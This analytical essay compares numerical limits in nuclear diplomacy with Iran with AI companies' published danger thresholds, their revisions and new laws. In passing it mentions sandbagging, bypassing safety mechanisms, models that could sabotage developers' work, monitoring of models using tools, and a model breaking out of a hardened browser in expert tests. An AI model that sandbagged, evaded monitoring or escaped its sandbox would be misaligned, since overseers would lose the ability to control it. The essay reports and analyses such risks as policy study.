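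Iran stayed below that amount. According to the IAEA, it had produced about 410 kilograms by November 2013 but held only 196 kilograms as gas. It had turned much of the rest into oxide for reactor fuel, which would take time to convert back.

The speech may deserve less credit than this suggests. Iran had already removed about half of its 20 per cent gas from the stockpile by August 2012, a month before Netanyahu spoke. The line also didn't restrict the number of centrifuges. Between August 2012 and November 2013, Iran increased its installed centrifuges from about 12,000 to about 19,000, which would have let it enrich any given stockpile faster. An interim deal with six world powers then stopped production of 20 per cent uranium.

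### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran accepted temporary limits and close monitoring, and the other parties lifted sanctions. Erästö's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme* explains that the negotiators set the limits to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, to at least a year. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stockpile and use a limited number of centrifuges. The limit on centrifuges avoided the main weakness of Netanyahu's line, because Iran could not make up for a low stockpile by adding machines.

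Even the stockpile limit could cause confusion. Davenport (2025), in *Trump Touts Progress on Iran Nuclear Deal*, gives it as about 200 kilograms, while Erästö gives 300. Both figures are correct, because 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas contains about 200 kilograms of uranium. But Erästö compares the 300 with an IAEA figure that counts only uranium, and so concludes that Iran had 15 times the permitted amount in October 2023, rather than about 22 times.

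Inspectors could monitor Iran's nuclear programme unusually closely. Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA look beyond the sites a state has declared. Cameras and other equipment covered the places where Iran enriched uranium and made centrifuge parts.

Iran was complying with the nuclear deal when President Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. It was enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, while promising to return to full compliance if the other parties did. Raising the enrichment level had become a way for Iran to apply pressure, because foreign governments could see each increase and Iran could offer to reverse it, although its engineers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

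Monitoring declined over the same period. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed cameras in June 2022. The IAEA still visited the main enrichment plants, and in January 2023 its inspectors found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at Fordow, an underground site. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while workers were replacing a cylinder. The agency found no sign that Iran was accumulating uranium enriched above 60 per cent, and said it had no further questions. Although the measurement was precise, it still took judgment to decide whether a few particles meant that Iran had crossed a threshold.

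### An unwritten ceiling at 60 per cent

After indirect talks in Oman in May 2023, Iran and the United States reportedly reached an understanding to reduce tensions. Neither government published its terms, and reports of them differed. The New Arab's *Iran, US nearing informal pact on nuclear capabilities* (2023), based on a New York Times report, described an unwritten agreement under which Iran would not enrich beyond 60 per cent. Davenport's *United States, Iran Resume Nuclear Talks* (2023) cited officials who said that Iran would also cap its stockpile of uranium enriched to that level. In a third version, Iran would dilute some of its 60 per cent uranium, accumulate the rest more slowly and install no new advanced centrifuges at Fordow.

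Iran could keep to the first limit while producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent as fast as its centrifuges allowed, but it would break the second if the stockpile grew at all. The deal also covered prisoners, frozen Iranian money, missile sales to Russia and attacks by Iranian-backed groups on Americans in Iraq and Syria.

Both governments had reasons not to write the deal down. A 2015 US law lets Congress review any nuclear agreement with Iran and potentially block the sanctions relief. If each side took its own steps without a written agreement, President Biden might avoid that review. Iran's leaders had political reasons not to publicize a deal with the United States.

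The IAEA's figures suggest that Iran held back for a while. Its stockpile of 60 per cent uranium rose from 87.5 kilograms in February 2023 to 114 in May, or about 9 kilograms a month. It then grew by under 3 kilograms a month, to 128 by late October. Iran also let the agency install some new monitoring equipment, though this began before June and followed a separate agreement with the IAEA. In September Iran and the United States exchanged prisoners, and the United States released $6 billion for Iran to spend on humanitarian goods.

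The understanding then broke down over Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, not over uranium. Iran supported Hamas, and after the attack the United States and Qatar blocked Iran's access to the money. Iranian-backed groups also began attacking American forces in Iraq and Syria. Erästö judges that the understanding had apparently collapsed by the end of the year.

Some critics had thought it a bad deal from the start. Singh (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Diplomacy*, argued that the United States saw such deals as de-escalation while Iran used them to consolidate its gains. Iran was only twelve days from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and slowing the growth of its stockpile would not lengthen that time much. Iran would also probably make a bomb at a secret site, where a promise about Fordow would mean little. Each limited deal treated Iran's latest advance as the new starting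 point. The cap in 2015 was 3.67 per cent, and by 2023 American negotiators were apparently trying to hold Iran at 60 per cent.

Supporters of the talks replied that nothing stronger was available. Brew (2023) wrote in *How the U.S. and Iran Might Reach a Nuclear ‘Understanding’* that neither side would consider much more than a limited understanding. Davenport conceded that a cap would not affect Iran's ability to make material for one bomb, but argued that it would slow production of material for more bombs and give inspectors more time to notice. In her view, a single weapon would not give Iran a nuclear deterrent.

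Singh was right about the concession, since Iran would have been very close to a bomb even if it had kept to a 60 per cent ceiling. He wanted more pressure instead, including stricter enforcement of oil sanctions, a stronger military threat and perhaps the return of UN sanctions. Other governments later tried most of this. UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran, but by the end of 2026 none of these measures had secured the enriched uranium. Pressure might have worked better in 2023, when Iran had less than a third as much 60 per cent uranium as it had when the bombing began.

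### From a measured stockpile to an unknown one

After the understanding lapsed, Iran's stockpile of 60 per cent uranium more than tripled, reaching 275 kilograms in February 2025 and about 441 in June. Davenport had earlier estimated that 114 kilograms could yield nearly three bombs, so 441 kilograms was enough for about ten after further enrichment. The ceiling on the enrichment percentage outlasted the understanding, however. The IAEA did not report that Iran was producing uranium at 90 per cent, the level that Israeli officials had publicly suggested would trigger military action.

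The American limit on Iranian enrichment kept changing. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested in April 2025 that Iran could continue to enrich, then said a deal would prohibit it. On 4 May Trump said he would accept only "total dismantlement", and three days later he said he had not decided whether to allow limited enrichment. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader offered to return to low enrichment, give up the highly enriched stockpile and accept more intrusive monitoring if sanctions ended.

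Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had assessed that year that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Staying below 90 per cent enrichment did not protect Iran, so its leaders, and perhaps others, have less reason to trust such a limit in future.

The United States and Iran negotiated again in February 2026. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, reports that Iran offered to stop enriching for several years, then resume at up to 20 per cent without accumulating uranium gas. Witkoff objected that 20 per cent was more than five times the 2015 limit. Davenport argues that the percentage alone does not measure the danger, because breakout time also depends on the centrifuges and the stockpile. Her account relies partly on recordings of Witkoff's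 briefings, and she had not seen the Iranian proposal. She too thought it fell short of an effective safeguard. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

The bombing also ended most of the measurement. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the day of the first attack, of which the agency had verified 432.9. The agency could not say how much existed a year later, or where it was. Satellite images had shown vehicles near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but such images cannot show the uranium's enrichment level or weight.

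Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, and the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That month Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

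The United States and Iran tried to negotiate a new written limit during the war. In June 2026 American officials released what they described as the text of a preliminary deal. Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported that the deal required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reported that by early December the fighting was still going on and mediation had almost stalled.

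| Period | Limit | Form | Verification | Iran's 60% stockpile, from IAEA reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to November 2013 | About 240 kg of 20% uranium gas, as analysts understood it | Public Israeli threat | IAEA inspections of declared sites | None |
| January 2016 to May 2019 | 3.67%; about 200 kg of uranium | Published agreement | Inspections, cameras and wider access | None |
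| May 2019 to May 2023 | 2015 limits, which Iran increasingly exceeded; later, Israeli warnings about 90% | Published agreement and public threats | Declining from February 2021 | 114 kg in May 2023 |
| June to October 2023 | Reportedly 60%, perhaps with a limit on the stockpile | Unwritten understanding | Inspections of declared sites, with some new monitors | 128 kg in October 2023 |
| Late 2023 to June 2025 | Warnings about 90%, then shifting American demands | Public statements | Inspections of declared sites | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, partly estimated |
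| June 2025 to December 2026 | American demand for no enrichment; June 2026 text on dilution | Public demands, then a preliminary deal | No access to enrichment plants | Unknown |

### Form, inspection or interests

Whether a limit was written down does not explain these outcomes well. In 2006 the UN Security Council began ordering Iran to suspend all enrichment. Its orders were public, exact and legally binding, but Iran kept enriching. Iran did stay below Netanyahu's line, which had no legal force. The 2015 agreement was not a treaty, but it worked well for over three years. The 2023 understanding was unwritten, yet the stockpile grew more slowly for several months.

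The form of a limit affected what happened when a country approached or exceeded it. Outsiders could show that Iran was exceeding the 2015 limits and by how much, but they could not tell whether it was exceeding those in the 2023 understanding because they did not know its terms. In Pakistan's case, a private letter did not stop the aid, but a public statute eventually did.

Iran complied best when inspectors had the widest access, which makes inspection look like a more promising explanation, but Iran had accepted the inspections and the limits in the same bargain, in return for sanctions relief. When the relief ended, it withdrew from both. Inspectors also reported Iran's move to 60 per cent but could not stop it. No inspectors were at Kahuta in Pakistan, and American intelligence found out about the enrichment anyway.

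The parties' changing interests explain more. Reagan needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan, and Bush needed it much less. Trump opposed Obama's agreement with Iran, and Iran saw little reason to keep its side after he withdrew. The war in Gaza made it politically difficult for Biden to let Iran spend the money he had released.

An explanation based on a government's interests can easily become circular if the only evidence for those interests is what the government did. The Pakistani case largely avoids this problem because officials recorded the priority they gave to Afghanistan before they made the decisions. The evidence on Iran is weaker, since historians don't yet have the internal documents. Interests also don't explain why Iran stopped at 60 per cent rather than 70 or 80. It probably wanted to avoid an attack, and the warnings about 90 per cent gave it a number to stay below.

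These cases are also too closely connected to count as separate tests. Iran's leaders negotiated in 2023 knowing what had happened to the 2015 agreement, and in 2026 after being bombed during the previous talks. The United States was a party to most of the bargains, so some of the instability may come from changes of president rather than from numerical limits in general.

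## What AI companies' published thresholds say and how they have been revised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for AI that helps people make biological weapons. Each one describes a kind of user and the help a model gives them, rather than a measurable quantity such as a level of uranium enrichment, so somebody has to judge whether a particular model fits the description.

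### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one covers new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A system reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the system instead of recruiting one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds.

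OpenAI's lower level covers models that give a novice "meaningful" help, wording that Karnofsky thought too loose. A model reaches the Critical level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level, for models that help actors with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

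| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| What the company then does | Keeps up its existing protections, including filters on what users ask and receive | Puts adequate safeguards in place before release | Has an internal body approve a safety case before general release |
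| Higher threshold | Replaces a world-leading specialist in work on a new weapon | Lets an expert create a dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention | None |
| What the company then does | Extends its protections to more uses and advises policymakers | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards | Not applicable |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

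The choice of baseline affects how strict these thresholds are. If a company compares each new model with the tools already available, a series of small improvements may never count as significant help. OpenAI avoids this by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline for its higher threshold but gives no baseline for the lower one.

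For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry have security roughly at RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by the world's leading state hackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. It plans instead to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider set of uses.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Anthropic's list of thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks, the field in which OpenAI announced its first Critical model. The same model could therefore require added safeguards during development under OpenAI's framework without crossing any of Anthropic's published thresholds.

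### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave every company a percentage on each criterion, with a quotation and a reason for the score.

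Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
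| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds belong to the last area, where even the best practice was poor. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The company would then translate this into set values for two measurements, one of how dangerous the model is and one of how well the safeguards work. If the danger measurement passes its set value, the safeguard measurement must also pass its own, or the company pauses.

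Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later, and used phrases such as "may consider" for the most important actions, including a pause.

The scores have limitations. The criteria came from an ideal framework that SaferAI had published, so the companies were measured against the assessors' own views of good practice. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it has written. Anthropic was scored before it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

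Anthropic had already replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold in October 2024. Its reasons were sensible: a fixed test may miss a new danger or raise a false alarm, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. But an outsider can check a test score more easily than an argument. Google DeepMind made a similar change in 2025, when it replaced a cyber threshold based on a tenfold fall in the cost of a serious attack with one based on additional severe harm.

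### Whether to "observe or expect"

Anthropic's numerical threshold for automated AI research can be reached in two ways. One is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of AI progress, with AI itself plausibly a major cause.

Progress here means growth in what models can do, and this growth multiplies from year to year. Suppose that in a normal year companies triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Researchers who get twice as much done have not necessarily doubled the rate, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

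Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since version 3.0 of the policy. In April, it explained in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026) that readers could have taken the February wording to mean a doubling of either progress or researchers' productivity, and that it meant progress. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI, because the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

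The July revision made the threshold harder to reach, but people still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached it that month. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

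Better data might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two is near the middle of that range. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the same evidence that Anthropic had probably crossed it.

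The word "or" also matters, and a reader who knew only that the threshold was "double" could not have predicted either of Anthropic's statements about whether it was met. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told American financial regulators that it had determined the threshold was met. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first was about a single model and the second was about the company's expected progress.

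### How Anthropic's policy changed before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Each level had a list of required controls. Anthropic would test models every three months and keep a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, between its tests and the dangerous capability.

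A year later the company admitted that it had not fully followed the policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the margin because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. It also changed the threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own, so that reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

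These changes removed promises that Anthropic had found it could not keep precisely, or that no longer seemed to match the danger. They also gave the company more room for judgement. Anthropic said one lesson of the first year was that it needed "more flexibility".

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its policy. The standard already did not require the company to be able to stop employees working for the most sophisticated foreign governments from stealing a model. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may well be right, but the company made the change eight days before it first applied the standard to a model.

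### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the original policy's central pledge that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to pause.

One of the thresholds that the pledge depended on was AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling it out confidently was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite.

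The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company only to its own plans. The main reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also cited the unclear science of evaluation, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company was likely to meet alone.

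Anthropic's earlier policy was less firm than the company implies when it describes the policy as having applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. From 2024, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 made this exception the normal rule.

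Version 3 still contains promises to delay development, but they apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and they depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
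| Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the others. The company gave this situation as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and it has made clear since April that nothing in the policy prevents this.

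Anthropic replaced the old pledge with reporting duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose, the report needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals since completed or changed. One was to find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, which Anthropic says it achieved in October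 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, and kept only the much higher one for replacing all research staff or dramatically speeding up progress. This was only a partial retreat. Under the old policy, crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to explain how a model might pursue its own goals and how the company had reduced that risk. The new policy calls for a similar explanation when a company relies heavily on AI systems that could sabotage its work, and Anthropic had already promised to write one for its strongest models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

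### The objections to version 3

Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. The list includes the rewrite. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not provide assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions aggressively. These sacrifices are evidence about the company's priorities, but they don't replace a rule that would bind it when its priorities change.

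A second worry is that other developers could use the rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), raises this concern and points out that frameworks like Anthropic's became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic had promised to pause more clearly than any other company, so the others can now cite its judgement that the promise was unwise.

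Whether Anthropic was right depends mostly on what would have happened if it had paused. In the repeated game, each side held back because the other did. No other company had promised to pause if Anthropic did, so its pledge secured no restraint from rivals, which supports the company's reasoning. But a pledge may work in other ways, such as by alarming governments into action or putting pressure on employees at other companies. Amodei himself believes in this sort of influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says that rivals then take more interest in the practice. In the same essay he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

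### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework "a living document". That version graded models on four levels in each category of risk. The second version, in April 2025, kept only two of those levels, High and Critical.

OpenAI's revised framework also dropped persuasion. Under the first version, a model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and planned to address it through rules for users instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought OpenAI should still track it. He also asked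 OpenAI's o3 model, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research.

OpenAI created a separate list for dangers it understood less well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms. They have no High or Critical thresholds for a model to cross.

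*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written soon after the change, calls the High threshold for cyber capabilities vague and objects that it requires a model to automate attacks. A model could make human attackers far more effective without automating anything. It was also unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before deciding its safeguards were good enough.

The best-known addition is a clause about rivals. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before adjusting them, OpenAI would confirm that the overall danger had changed, publicly admit that it was making the adjustment, and check that doing so would not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It would also remain more protective than the rival.

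Stelling and colleagues worry that clauses of this kind could weaken standards across the industry, as each company lowers its own to match those of a less careful rival. OpenAI's last condition should limit this, since the least careful company could not use the clause. But every other company could still lower its standards towards that company's. The condition would also be hard to apply, because a company seldom knows exactly what safeguards its rivals have. Google DeepMind reserved more freedom that year, saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

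OpenAI still judged Astra against the existing threshold in September 2026 and found that the model met it, although the timing of the August rewriting that Constantin reported had looked suspicious because Astra was then close to the Critical level.

### Whether publication slowed the changes

Anthropic revised its policy three times between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then issued five new versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Publishing its thresholds evidently did not stop the company from changing them often, and the changes became more frequent as models improved.

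The revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it had removed something from a public report, but it also replaced its promise to give the complete report to all regularly cleared staff with a promise to give it to at least 200 employees.

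No one can compare these changes with those a company would have made to a private policy, so any slowing effect is impossible to measure. There is better evidence that readers could scrutinize the changes. They found the ambiguity that Anthropic corrected in April, METR could compare the company's conclusions with its wording, and Calvin could name the commitment that had been removed. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing marked-up copies and a list of changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether those changes were corrections or retreats.

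Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. In November, Anthropic instead declared that its research threshold had been met. This gives limited support to published thresholds. Since February, crossing the threshold had required the company to pause only if one of the conditions about rivals applied, so the declaration had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, dates Anthropic's first warning to a filing of 2 November, three days before METR's review appeared. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued, which may have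 encouraged candour more than the safety policy did.

On this evidence, publication made the revisions visible and helped critics to respond to them, but it did little to prevent them.

### What the law requires

Some companies now have to put thresholds in writing, but the main laws leave them to choose where the thresholds are.

| Law | What the developer must write | Who can read it | Who chooses the threshold | Maximum fine |
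|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | A framework with measurable levels of risk, including one that the model has not yet reached | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where needed | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | A framework that explains how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds | The public | The developer | $1 million per violation |
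| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A framework similar to California's | The public | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code comes closest to specifying what a threshold must cover. Signatories have to consider four dangers, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed the code a few months after it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so it has to assess for European regulators a danger it no longer tracks under its own policy.

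California goes further on revisions by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found, but a company can still loosen a threshold if it gives a reason. California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

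The New York legislature's 2025 bill originally went further and would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have given regulators and courts a say in setting the limit. The governor's amendments replaced the ban with rules close to California's.

Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy and deals with the legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI has done much the same since May 2026 with its Frontier Governance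 Framework. Calvin objects that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than the policy and contains no binding rules on models used inside the company. Companies may have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since legal definitions differ from place to place and a safety policy has to change quickly. But if regulators can enforce only the legal one, a company can make its more ambitious promises in the other without risking a fine for breaking them.

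## What AI companies did when a dangerous capability came close

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each built a model that could find unknown flaws in well-defended software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for this ability and Anthropic's policy did not, but both companies restricted access to it. Both also stopped some training that year, mostly because of what their models had done rather than a threshold.

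### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It also paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

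The case for a precautionary determination like this one is that acting too late is much worse than acting too early. A company that acts too early loses a few weeks, but if it waits for proof, that proof may be an attack on somebody's computers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the requirements that the determination added. The company already required automated monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. Work with Astra also had to meet the company's strictest security standard, and much of that work was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth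 as much computing power as the models it covered.

Some development of Astra continued. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models that lack sufficient safeguards, but this requirement never clearly applied. On 28 August, when OpenAI restarted its largest training run, for a future version of Astra, it had not yet found that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September it announced both that finding and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed the finding to avoid a halt, but OpenAI itself decided when Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were ready.

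OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was dangerous. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws recently found in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

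OpenAI interpreted its threshold cautiously, even though this meant more expensive safeguards and a restricted product. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described successful attacks on only a few, so it could have used this wording to argue that Astra fell short.

### What the Critical finding changed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users could ask for defensive help, such as secure code review, but could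 not have the model create attacks.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, particularly long ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but the task would end for developers using the model through their own software.

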